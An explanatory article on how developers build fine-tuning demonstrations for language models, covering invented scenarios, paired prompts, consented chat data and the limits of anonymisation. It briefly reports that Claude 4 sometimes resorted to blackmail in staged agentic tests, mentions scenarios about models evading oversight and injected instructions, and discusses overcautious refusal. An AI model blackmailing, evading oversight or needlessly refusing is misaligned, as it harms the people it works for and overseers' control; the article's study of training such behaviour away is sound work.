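# Invented and consented scenarios as training demonstrations for language models

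## Scenarios, demonstrations and what makes them safe

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns to do this in pretraining, when developers have it predict the next word across an enormous body of documents. A model fresh from pretraining is a poor assistant and may respond to a question by rambling, repeating itself or adding more questions. Developers therefore train it further. One standard way is to show it examples of an assistant behaving well. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs a situation with the response the model should learn to give. Real conversations are private, and some of the most important kinds are rare, so developers invent many situations, disguise others, and take others from people who agreed to share them.

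In an ordinary case, a woman writes that her father has early dementia and wants to stay in his own house. Her brother wants to sell it and pay for a care home, and she is exhausted and has to answer him by Sunday. A good reply might separate the question of care from that of money, ask what her father can still decide, suggest a medical assessment or a short trial stay before anyone sells the house, and point out that the Sunday deadline is only her brother's. It would leave the decision to the family. Her message and the reply, stored together, make one demonstration.

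People will disagree about whether that reply is best. Some developers settle such questions in a behaviour specification, a written statement of how a model should behave and why, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that Anthropic built almost entirely from situations of this type, in which a user faces an ethically ambiguous choice and asks for advice. A model rewrites the draft reply until it fits the relevant part of the constitution.

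### How a model learns from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce the responses in a set of demonstrations. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out, and each factor depends on the situation and on whatever part of the response is already there. SFT adjusts the model so that the demonstrated responses become more probable. The quantity it drives down, the loss, is

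loss = − Σ log p(response | situation)

with the sum running over every demonstration in the dataset. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an average, which has the same minimum.

For example, if a response is three tokens long and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.045, and its negative natural logarithm is about 3.1. The second token alone accounts for 2.3 of that, so training pushes hardest on the token the model gave the lowest probability. The user's message usually carries no penalty. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) set the weight of the prompt in the loss to zero when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Self-Instruct*. The model therefore learns to reply to the exhausted daughter without being trained to write like her.

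Because the loss is a plain sum, a situation weighs roughly as much as its share of the examples, though longer responses count for more because they contribute more tokens. The shares in real datasets are very uneven. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose SFT stage uses about 2.1 million examples. Of these, 302,406, about one in seven, come from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share. Another 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a collection that volunteers wrote, and 69, or one in 30,000, are "hardcoded" examples. Safety examples are also a small share of the data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which include about 4,000 that teach the model to refuse unsafe requests, compared with 497,000 on following instructions and 822,000 on using tools in conversation.

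A situation's share of the training examples measures how strongly it influences the model during training, but is only a rough guide to what the model ends up doing. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 model that was fine-tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen pairs, each a thousandth of the set, and performed comparably to much larger models.

A situation missing from the dataset adds no term to the training loss, so the model learns nothing from it directly. How the model behaves in that situation depends on what carries over from the rest of its training. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant model, could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. Good conduct carried over less well in Anthropic's Claude 4. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all of its training data on good conduct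 was ordinary chat without tools, and in staged tests where it had tools and a goal of its own, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. They suspect that where training examples run out, a model falls back on habits from pretraining, including what it picked up from science fiction about how an AI behaves in such a plot. Yet training on advice to human users, with no tools and no plot against the AI, greatly reduced the blackmail.

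A dataset can also leave gaps within the conversations it contains. Every demonstration is a good response throughout, so the model learns to continue text that somebody else wrote well, but in use it continues its own text. If it opens its reply to the daughter by taking the brother's side, no demonstration has shown it how to recover from there. Jiang and colleagues list these compounding errors as a known weakness of SFT, inherited from older work on training machines by imitation. Nathan Lambert gives the classic result from that work in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: if an imitator errs at a rate ε on each step, its total loss over L steps can grow as fast as εL², so doubling the length can quadruple the loss. Lambert warns that the bound is an analogy for language models rather than a guarantee, because its assumptions do not hold cleanly.

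### Where the situations come from

The situations come from four main sources. Somebody may invent a situation, or adapt it from a real case and change the details that would identify anyone. Both kinds are fictionalised scenarios. The other two sources are consented conversations, in which the user agreed to the conversation's collection and use. Some are staged by people who agreed to play a part, and others are real exchanges that users chose to share. The daughter's message could have come from any of these sources. A writer could have made her up, a social worker could have changed the illness and the town in a case from the files, a paid participant could have played her, or she could have written the message herself and agreed to its use.

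Three of the four appear in a single project. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked hired labellers to make up arbitrary tasks, requiring only that they be varied. They also used waiting-list applications in which people described what they wanted to do with OpenAI's service. One labeller turned these into vague, general task descriptions that left out applicants' particulars, and others wrote prompts to match. Once an early model was running, the team collected prompts from users of a test page called the Playground. Whenever users switched to an InstructGPT model there, they saw a notice that their prompts could be used for training. The team left out prompts from customers who had built the model into their own products, because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground. The usual example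 of staged conversation is OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote both the user's side and the assistant's.

The situation and the response in a demonstration can come from different sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the prompts of real WildChat users but replaces the answers they got from older models with new ones from GPT-4.1. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns real user queries into templates and fills them with other material to generate training data at scale. Calling such datasets "real" or "synthetic" obscures which parts of each example came from users and which were generated.

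Over four years, training demonstrations have shifted heavily from human-written to model-generated. The SFT training set for InstructGPT held 11,295 prompts from labellers and 1,430 from customers, and people wrote all the demonstrations. In December 2022 Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to produce about 52,000 instructions from 175 hand-written tasks. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Stanford's Alpaca soon followed with 52,000 generated examples for under $500, according to the practitioner's survey *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*. By June 2024 NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* put the generated share of its alignment data at over 98%, with about 20,000 human-annotated items in the whole process. Lambert now judges that synthetic generation "has largely won" for SFT,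 because strong models write better answers at scale than most people can. Lambert still sees a role for people on the hardest problems and wherever somebody has to establish the right answer.

### Two senses of "safe"

A demonstration can be safe because the response it shows is safe to imitate, or because making it harmed nobody. These are easy to confuse, and a dataset can meet one standard and fail the other. A kind and sensible reply to a daughter's message is still a problem if somebody took the message without her permission. If the daughter is invented, she has no privacy to violate, but the reply written for her may still be a bad one to imitate.

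Current practice relies on automatic checks of the responses. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) generates responses to safety-sensitive prompts and removes any that a content-moderation classifier flags as unsafe. This filter should catch abuse or instructions for a weapon, but it seems much less likely to catch a courteous reply that talks the daughter into selling the house. Having people write the responses doesn't guarantee safety either. Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. They left teaching the model to refuse for later work, partly because they worried it would over-generalise and refuse innocent requests.

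Making training demonstrations can harm several groups of people, including the users whose prompts are collected. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) points out that a real prompt exposes its author to the workers who read and annotate it, and again if the trained model memorises it and repeats it to a stranger. It proposes training on synthetic prompts instead, selected to resemble the real ones as a group.

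Dangerous content is a separate hazard. A dataset that teaches a model to decline harmful requests has to contain such requests, and a carelessly drafted response may answer them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* takes its refusal prompts from existing collections, including Harmful Tasks and Red-Team-2K.

People who write demonstrations may spend their days on violence, abuse or suicide. Ouyang and colleagues screened their labellers for how well they handled such material. Candidates had to agree with the researchers about 75% of the time when flagging sensitive text, and to score around 6 out of 7 for their own responses to sensitive prompts. These tests did not measure how the work affects the people doing it. Nineteen of the roughly 40 labellers answered an anonymous survey, and on the whole they enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair.

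Caution can also remove useful situations from the training data. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes how NVIDIA drew on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations, but removed potentially unsafe prompts from the SFT portion to avoid eliciting undesired dialogue. NVIDIA kept those prompts for a later stage of training that compares better and worse responses. Without that stage, the model would have had no examples in the area where a bad answer does the most harm.

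### Representativeness and coverage

Representativeness is how closely the mix of situations in a dataset matches the mix that arises in use. Coverage is whether the dataset has at least one example of each kind of situation that matters, however rare that kind is in use.

InstructGPT offers some early evidence that the mix matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared the results with a model trained on their own 13,000 or so demonstrations. They used about a million examples from each public collection, some 75 times as many. Despite the extra data, on prompts from OpenAI's customers, the T0 model's answers were preferred to the demonstration-trained model's only 27% of the time, and the FLAN model's only 30%. The public collections lean towards tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification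 and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison somewhat favors the model trained on demonstrations, since the test prompts came from the same service as some of its training prompts, and the public collections differ in the style of their answers as well as in their subjects.

The team's own demonstrations were not very representative either. Annotators marked 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as containing sensitive content, compared with 6.9% in the training data for a later stage, where four-fifths of the data came from customers. The team also removed near-duplicates and capped each user at 200 prompts, which adds variety but distorts how often each kind of request appears.

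Even a perfectly faithful sample can cover rare cases poorly. Suppose that in one conversation out of every 10,000, the user describes a family quarrel like the daughter's, but the brother has already begun emptying their father's bank account, which changes the right answer. A faithful sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about one such case, with a ten-thousandth of the weight in training, and may easily contain none. If the developers write 200 more and add them to a sample that has one, the dataset will cover financial abuse much better. But 201 of its 10,200 conversations, or about 2%, will now be such cases, compared with 0.01% in real use. A model trained on a dataset where the situation is nearly 200 times as common as in life might start responding to ordinary arguments over a house as if they involved theft.

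Generating more data does not remove the tension between covering a wide range of scenarios and mirroring what people really ask. A model asked for typical conversations tends to produce typical ones. Lambert notes that rare facts and styles thin out when models train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output, although mixing in human data and filtering carefully largely prevents this. In *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, NVIDIA used a separate source for each aim. It generated prompts from a list of about 3,000 topics to control the mix and widen the range of scenarios, and it took prompts from LMSYS conversations to reflect real requests. It then combined the prompts in what it calls a balanced ratio, which the developers chose without input from users.

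## How an invented scenario becomes a training example

Published pipelines create scenarios and answers in small steps, and much of the work is revision. A developer could instead ask a language model for ten thousand difficult situations in a single request, but many would be near-copies of one another, and the model's answers would only repeat what it already does. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and a team from Apple and Johns Hopkins University have each described their pipeline in enough detail to follow it from a written principle to a stored demonstration.

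### From a principle to a finished answer

Anthropic calls its dataset of users' ethical dilemmas "difficult advice". To build it, Kutasov and colleagues started from the failure they wanted to prevent, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. They split the constitution into sections that different prompts could address, and had Claude list the principles relevant to this failure. Claude proposed several types of prompt for each principle, then wrote a scenario for each type to test the principle. In one, the user must arbitrate a copyright dispute about AI-generated content. Claude then turned each scenario into a user's message and a system prompt, the standing instructions an assistant receives before the user writes anything.

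The branching is meant to add variety. For a related set of generated documents, Claude first listed a hundred document types, then split them into several thousand subtypes, and then wrote several texts for each subtype. Kutasov and colleagues say the same structure works for conversations. Branching doesn't remove all of Claude's repetitive habits, so their instructions for the documents also ban seven names, including Chen, Johnson and Emily.

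The first drafts of the users' messages did not sound human. Users greeted the assistant, introduced themselves by name, explained the whole background and wrote in tidy paragraphs, whereas real people more often just ask a question or give their information in no particular order. Some draft system prompts told the model that it had tools or information it plainly lacked, and the model then used its reply to dispute the premise. Kutasov and colleagues therefore included a sample reply with each draft prompt when they asked Claude to revise it. If the sample reply was a refusal to take part, the scenario was probably too far-fetched.

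Claude wrote the answer in two passes. For the first, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, including the relevant part of the constitution. For the second, they gave a fresh instance of Claude the whole exchange and the same part of the constitution, and had it rewrite the answer to fit the constitution better. This rewrite mattered more than any other step they tested. They used Claude Sonnet 4 rather than Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove.

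They also published one finished example, chosen at random. A cybersecurity architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of network capacity, and that attackers now exploit the delay. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. The reply gives no number, on the grounds that the decision needs the operations teams, the executives and perhaps the regulators. It suggests tiers, with automatic action for small, reversible measures and human sign-off for anything that could cut people's power. The revision step only partly worked, since the user's message opens without a greeting, as the guidance asks, but still runs to several orderly paragraphs with a full history of the problem.

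Google DeepMind adapted this method to train Gemini 3 Flash on data written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specification was a "traits document", a bulleted list of qualities the team wanted the model to show, and was much shorter than a constitution. The team split the list into single traits and had Gemini write a scenario for each one in which the trait would affect what the assistant did. A critique step then checked that the scenario was realistic and would bring the trait out naturally.

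At this point, the team found it useful to check the model's default answer, the one it gave with no added instructions. If that answer was full of platitudes, they could change the message so that a good reply had to address specific details. For example, stock advice about talking openly might pass as a reply to a message about a brother and sister who disagree about their father's care. It no longer answers the message if the brother also wants to sell the house and needs an answer by Sunday.

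Gemini then answered with the trait in its system prompt and was instructed not to exaggerate the trait or mention the document. In a separate conversation, it critiqued and rewrote the answer to keep it realistic and unperformed. The team advises anyone on a small budget to save the best model for this step, because that model can turn even a bad draft into a better answer than it would write in a single attempt, as long as it may rewrite the whole draft. A grading step discarded unrealistic or weak examples. Another step compared the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and removed prompts that were too similar to others. Finally, the team mixed the demonstrations with Gemini's ordinary SFT data, since many kinds of request don't call for any of the listed traits.

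Both teams take the added instructions out before training. The response comes from a model that has the guidance in view, so it is a sample from

p(response | situation, guidance)

but training raises the probability of that same response without it:

p(response | situation)

Removing the guidance from the training example trains the model to give by default an answer that it previously gave only when the guidance was in its prompt. If the guidance stayed in, the model might learn only to follow guidance when it is present. The scenario's own system prompt stays because it is part of the situation. In the power-grid example, that prompt tells the assistant that it advises on critical infrastructure.

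### Changing one fact

Comparing embeddings catches prompts on similar subjects, but two scenarios can share almost no words and still pose the same choice. A nurse who understates a waiting time in the records and an engineer who understates a crack's length in an inspection report face the same decision in different settings. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by planning the decisions before the settings. They used the same open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, for writing, critiquing and judging, and as the model to be trained.

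The model first wrote what the researchers call behavioural contrasts. Each pairs an honest course of action with what the actor might do instead, in at most a dozen words and with no setting. The model's instructions were to count two contrasts as the same if one sentence could state both, and to return a short list rather than pad it. The contrasts cover three sources of trouble: a user who may mean harm, outside material such as an email or web page containing instructions of doubtful origin, and a model with its own reasons to evade oversight or protect a goal.

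A program assigned the contrasts in turn across twelve domains, from health and medicine to games. For each, the model wrote a seed scenario of one or two sentences that included some pressure against the right choice. A separate call to the same model acted as critic and removed seeds that were too specific, didn't belong in their domain, or had no believable good version or no believable bad one. The critic was supposed to keep a seed if it was unsure about the quality, but drop it if it was unsure whether the seed repeated another. This left 935 seeds.

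The model made eight attempts to write a matched pair from each seed, aiming each attempt at a different section of the specification. A matched pair is two nearly identical tasks that differ in one fact, which changes what a good assistant should do. In one task the assistant should help, and in the other it should decline, hold back, check or ask permission. For both tasks the model wrote a rubric of five to eight pass-or-fail criteria, an answer meant to pass and two answers meant to fail.

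In the pair that Zhang and colleagues print in full, an AI system manages the data of an ecological monitoring project, and a researcher asks it to combine an old dataset with the current one. The project lead approves. In one version the approval lets the system keep the old data for later queries, and in the other it covers a single analysis. The prompt adds a temptation, which is that the system runs faster when it holds on to old data. A good answer does the analysis in both versions and keeps the data only in the first. (The researcher's name is Dr Chen.)

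Each pair had to pass three checks:

- **Consistency.** The good answer must satisfy every criterion in the rubric, and each bad answer must fail the criteria it was written to fail.
- **Fit with the specification.** No criterion may require something that the specification forbids, and the good answer may not breach it.
- **Difficulty.** The model answers the prompts without seeing the specification, and at least one of the two answers must fail its rubric. A pair that the model already handles would teach it little.

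When a pair failed, the model received an explanation and could revise it within a fixed budget. Eight attempts at each of 935 seeds yielded 7,137 accepted pairs, a success rate of about 95%.

The SFT demonstrations are new answers, not the good answers written for these checks. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt with the whole specification in its context. The researchers discarded answers that broke any part of the specification, kept the one with the best rubric score among the rest, and removed the specification before training. If no answer complied, they dropped the prompt. They also trained on the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer, which averaged about 2,200 tokens, compared with 500 for the answer. Kutasov and colleagues turned this hidden reasoning off, so in their data the reasons for the advice appear in the advice itself.

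The weak point is that one model does all the judging. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers who build tests, lists having a model grade itself or related models among the common faults. A misreading of the specification can pass every check if author and judge share it, and the judge here had instructions to find no conflict between rubric and specification when it was unsure. The printed example may contain such a misreading. Its rubric fails an answer that does the analysis and then clears the old data, because the project lead had allowed the system to keep it. But clearing the data arguably follows the specification, under which the assistant should not accumulate capabilities beyond what the current task requires, even if somebody offers more.

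### One scenario from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a demonstration for the section "Act within sanctioned limits" in Zhang and colleagues' specification. Under this section, the assistant is, among other things, to avoid side effects that the people it works for would not approve, and to check with them when it is uncertain. The developer might write the contrast "uses the approval it has vs acts on approval it expects". The developer then sets this contrast in a small organisation and writes a seed scenario in which an assistant handles email for a community garden where one plot looks abandoned and people on the waiting list are getting impatient.

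In a first draft, the garden's secretary says hello, gives her name and explains how the waiting list works. The system prompt claims that the assistant can open the committee's minutes, although it has no tool for doing so. The developer fixes both. The new system prompt says that the assistant handles the garden's correspondence and that anything it writes under the heading SEND goes out at once. The secretary now pastes in the line from the minutes herself:

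"can you sort plot 14, nobody's touched it since march and the waiting list people keep ringing me. from last night's minutes: plot 14, release approved. need an email telling mr penhallow and one offering it to ines who's next. before the weekend pls"

For the second version, the developer changes only the words from the minutes, which now read "plot 14, vote on release moved to thursday". The committee has authorised the release of the plot in the first version but not in the second, where an email telling Mr Penhallow that he has lost his plot would be false.

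The rubrics follow from that difference. With approval, the model passes if it sends both emails without asking for permission again and tells Mr Penhallow how to collect anything he has left there. Without approval, it passes if it sends neither, says the vote hasn't happened yet, and gives the secretary something she can use.

The developer then tries both prompts on a model that has not seen the specification. If the model gets both right, the pair is too easy, so the developer adds "whole committee thinks it should go" to both messages, which still differ in only one fact. The addition changes nothing in the first version, since the committee has already voted. In the second, it makes Thursday's vote look like a formality, and a hurried assistant might send the emails.

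With the specification in view, the model's first answer to the second version might be: "I must act within sanctioned limits and therefore cannot process this request." It sends nothing, which is correct, but it recites the rule and gives the secretary no help. A rewrite keeps the decision and changes the rest:

"I haven't sent either email yet because, according to the minutes, the committee doesn't vote until Thursday. I've drafted both below, so if the committee approves, you can send them on Friday morning and still be done before the weekend. If you'd like to hear from Mr Penhallow sooner, I can write today and ask whether he still wants the plot."

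The answer to the first version is shorter. It puts the two emails under SEND and mentions that Mr Penhallow should contact the secretary about his tools. The developer then deletes the contrast, the rubrics, the specification and the rejected drafts. Two demonstrations remain, each made up of a system prompt, a message and a reply.

A model trained on only one version could learn the wrong lesson. From a thousand examples like the second, it could reduce its loss by learning to hold every email, whatever the minutes said. Google DeepMind describes how a dataset full of cases that call for a trait can teach a model to show that trait always. One of its early models learned to ask for clarification of even the simplest questions. With both versions in the data, a model that holds every email is wrong half the time, and the line from the minutes is the only difference between the prompts that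 determines which answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues did not test this argument for pairs directly. They compared their full method with simpler ones, but did not compare paired with unpaired prompts while holding everything else fixed. Pairing also sets the proportions in advance, so half the prompts in such a dataset call for holding back in some way. That is surely far more than in ordinary use, where most secretaries who ask for an email are entitled to send it.

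### Choosing situations for the whole set

A good pair covers one decision, so to cover many decisions, developers choose features that should vary across the dataset and then check that each feature has examples.

Writing a scenario usually starts with its subject matter. Zhang and colleagues crossed their twelve domains with the three sources of trouble to get 36 combinations, which they used to guide the writing without requiring an equal number of scenarios for each. The grid helps the scenarios cover a range of subjects but does little to make them representative of what people ask, because the researchers adapted the domains from earlier work instead of deriving them from a count of real requests. National security and health are each one domain, for example, though many more people presumably ask an assistant about their health.

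Grids also grow quickly. Adding three levels of severity, two conversation lengths and ten languages would turn the 36 combinations into 2,160. If the 14,274 prompts in the SIGMA dataset were spread evenly, each combination would get six or seven. A developer can't fill every combination well, so they have to decide which ones matter.

The right response depends on how severe the case is. Anthropic asks test builders to include more and less severe cases, with a written standard for telling them apart, and this advice also applies to training data. If every demonstration about low mood involved a person in immediate danger, a model might learn to give an emergency number to someone who has had a bad week at work. In the same guide, Anthropic asks for variation in tone and circumstances. The garden secretary is brisk and a little harassed. Another secretary might be apologetic, angry with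 Mr Penhallow, or writing on somebody else's behalf, but the committee's vote should carry the same weight in each case.

The number of turns is harder to vary because each later message has to make sense after the assistant's earlier reply, and the published pipelines mostly don't vary it. The demonstrations from both Google DeepMind and Zhang and colleagues stop after one exchange. Some failures can't appear in so short a conversation, such as Google DeepMind's example of a model that changes its answer when the user pushes back. In the garden example, the secretary might reply, "I'm the secretary, just send them." She has some authority, though perhaps not over plots, and a demonstration that ends after one exchange doesn't show the assistant what to do next. Anthropic's guide recommends including conversations in which the risk escalates or the context shifts.

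A representative set also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Somebody who asks which garden plants are poisonous to dogs probably owns a dog, but a poisoner would use most of the same words. Anthropic's constitution lists overcautious mistakes that Claude should avoid, including judging a request harmful by its superficial features and asking more questions than a simple task needs. It also lists failures in the other direction, such as helping a person who has clearly shown an intention to hurt others. A dataset that addressed only one of these lists would push the model towards the failures on the other.

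### Scenarios that local people recognise

Culture and language affect what people ask and what would help them. Anthropic's guide mentions slang, coded terms, local norms and crisis services, which all differ by region. A developer in California may not notice when a generated scenario about Dakar is wrong.

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and isiZulu. They chose ten categories of harm by combining existing lists with African policy work and advice from two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa. One category is "ethical and moral risk", meaning manipulation and deception that may not be illegal, which English-language safety datasets seldom cover.

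They then gave the language model Grok 3 a country or group of countries, a category and a subcategory, and had it write scenarios in English. They chose Grok 3 after trying several models, some of which lacked recent local knowledge or refused to write about sensitive subjects. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as aid organisations helping refugees in Goma, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo.

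Three native speakers rated each scenario on two five-point scales. The first measured whether the scenario was plausible and useful, and the second whether it reflected local life accurately. Each language had about 500 scenarios. For nine of the ten languages, at least 98.8% of ratings were good on both scales. For Wolof, the language of the Senegalese scenarios, 84.8% were good on the first scale and 86.0% on the second.

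Azime and colleagues do not explain the Wolof result. Senegal is the only mainly French-speaking setting among the ten, and Wolof has the least text on the web of any of the languages, so Grok 3 may have had less material to draw on. The reviewers may also have been stricter. Across the dataset, some disputed scenarios were built on English-centred ideas, and others described events too rare for the reviewers to have heard of. For the rare events, the researchers found news articles and Facebook posts showing that such things did happen. A local reviewer can therefore reject a realistic scenario because it is unfamiliar. The team settled disagreements by discussing them with the reviewers.

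The very high scores elsewhere deserve some caution because a rating of three, the middle of the scale, counted as good. Some reviewers were probably also judging scenarios set in a neighbouring country, since the Swahili scenarios cover the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya and Tanzania, but the paper lists Kenya as the Swahili team's country.

For each scenario, Grok 3 wrote two safe requests and two unsafe ones, again in English. For the Goma scenario, it wrote a question about how to register a charity there and a request for a fraudulent fundraising email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Keeping the setting constant should stop a model from treating every mention of Goma or refugees as suspicious. But these pairs are much looser than Zhang and colleagues'. The two requests differ in nearly every word, so a model could tell them apart by vocabulary alone.

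The template that produced them also pairs safe requests with low severity and unsafe ones with extreme severity, which leaves out mildly improper requests and legitimate questions about grave matters. For example, a refugee in Goma who has already sent money to a fundraiser and asks how to tell whether it is genuine would fit neither pairing.

Three native speakers then labelled every request as safe or unsafe. Google's translation service put the requests and responses into the ten languages, and reviewers corrected awkward phrasing and checked that each request still had the same intent. This review catches bad translations, but the sentences were still first written in English, and people who write in Wolof or Twi from the start may ask differently. The rating task also didn't let reviewers add situations that Grok 3 had failed to produce.

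## Using real conversations with consent or in disguise

The main reason to train on real users' conversations is that they include situations missing from scenarios written by models or reviewers. Developers can ask users to share their conversations or disguise the conversations to hide whose they are, but both approaches protect people less than they first seem to.

### What people agree to

Zhao, Ren and colleagues asked for consent unusually plainly when they collected WildChat, the source of about one in seven of Olmo 3's SFT examples. According to their paper, *WildChat* (2024), they put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they first had to accept an agreement that let the team collect their messages and device details, use these for research and product development, share or publish them, and keep them for as long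 as necessary. A second window asked them to confirm that they agreed to publication. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. A later public release runs to July 2025 and leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait* (2026).

As of August 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on what individuals write in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, so a user can consent through an account setting without ever looking at it. Opting out covers only new conversations, but anyone can keep a single exchange out of training by using a Temporary Chat. A parent or guardian may decide for a teenager's linked account.

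For business customers the default is reversed, and OpenAI trains on their data only if the organisation opts in. An organisation that builds a product on OpenAI's models can opt in to sharing inputs and outputs on behalf of its own customers, who may not know that OpenAI is involved.

Anthropic's May 2026 terms, set out in *Is my data used for model training?*, allow the company to train on individuals' chats with their permission. Incognito chats are excluded. The company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safeguards models even if the user has said no. According to *Updates to our consumer terms*, Anthropic keeps data for up to five years if the user agrees to training and for 30 days if the user declines.

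At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a thumbs up or down on one reply submits the entire conversation, which is probably more than most people expect to share. OpenAI may train on it even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic may keep it for up to five years, and unlinks it from the user's account before using it.

Participants who write or act out conversations for a dataset give the clearest consent, because they know from the start that they are producing data. OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers produced about 46,000 conversations, and experts wrote the 15,000 prompts in another collection, Dolly. But people writing for a dataset tend to avoid offensive content. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over several collections, it flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 0.53% in OpenAssistant and none in Dolly. WildChat's rate is probably unusually high because its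 users were anonymous, but training a model only on volunteers' prompts would still leave it with few examples of the requests that are hardest to answer well.

### The limits of consent

A daughter who writes about her father's dementia can agree to share her message, but nobody asks her father or brother, even though it contains her father's diagnosis and her brother's plans for the house. Messages that reveal other people's information are common. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) searched WildChat for personal disclosures and found a request for a recommendation letter that included a student's courses and marks, and a work email that reported how far a named business contact had lowered a price.

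Offering free access in exchange for consent also puts pressure on the people who need that access most. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that some WildChat users may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned. Refusing to share their conversations would have left them without a chatbot.

A person in crisis may click through any screen to get an answer. One WildChat user wrote that they felt lonely because their parents were divorcing, so they may have been young. Agreeing to two consent screens does not show that someone in that state thought about publication. The same doubt applies to the conversations about suicide and self-harm that users shared through feedback buttons, which Anthropic uses to test newer models.

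Withdrawing consent affects only future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* explains that after a user turns off the training setting, the company stops using that user's stored chats in new training runs. The chats remain in runs that have already started and in models that have already been trained. Each example slightly changes a very large number of the model's parameters, so the company has no single entry to delete. A published dataset is even harder to withdraw, because anyone who downloaded it has a copy.

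People who share also differ from people who don't, and researchers disagree about which way the difference runs. WildChat's creators thought that most of their users probably worked in IT, because the chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for software developers. They also suspected that anonymity attracted people with something to hide. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and most of what OpenAI's tool flagged was sexual. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, raise the opposite worry, that people who volunteer their chats hold back the sensitive ones. Both could be right. Someone might ask an anonymous public chatbot for erotic fiction but keep a question about a lump or a debt for a private account. (Sheahan and Carroll still found WildChat a usable stand-in for private traffic.)

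A few heavy users can shift the mix further. In a random sample of WildChat, writing stories was the most common task, but when Mireshghallah and colleagues took only one conversation per IP address, explaining things was the most common. Later WildChat data has sudden spikes in traffic that don't look like conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) discards everything from September 2024 onwards.

Relying on account settings for consent also leaves gaps in the sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed their data to be used to improve models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attachments. If a daughter had uploaded her father's care assessment, that conversation would be missing even if she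 had agreed to its use.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Developers usually remove personal details before they use or publish a conversation. A program looks for names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar items and deletes them or replaces them with labels, but it misses many.

Yu and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena Conversations, a public set of 33,000 conversations. Its publishers said they had tried their best to remove every conversation with identifying information. After dropping duplicates and very short messages, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 search the remaining 12,472 messages for six kinds of detail: full names, places, organisations, job titles, dates, and contact details or other unique identifiers. It flagged more than 6,000 pieces of text, in over a fifth of the messages.

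Most of the details GPT-3.5 flagged were harmless, such as the names of characters from *The Great Gatsby*. People then checked 150 pieces of each kind and judged 20.7% of the full names and 41.3% of the job titles to be truly sensitive, with the other kinds in between. Even at the lowest rate, well over a thousand sensitive details remained in a dataset that was supposed to have none. The true total is probably higher, since nobody checked the text that GPT-3.5 had not flagged. One user had pasted in their full work history, with employers and promotions, to get a summary for a profile.

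WildChat had similar problems. Its creators removed personal details with Microsoft's Presidio software and their own rules, and published internet addresses only in scrambled form, along with a country and state. They thought tracing a conversation to a person was infeasible. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a different detector over about 5,000 of the cleaned English conversations and found identifying details in over 70% of them. That figure overstates the danger because it includes the names of invented characters, but the researchers also found a real passport number and access codes for online services that looked valid. People often paste in whole documents for translation, names included, and about half of the translation requests contained identifying details. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on sensitive matters, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that a search for names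 and numbers would miss. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that WildChat's creators removed more material after researchers warned them.

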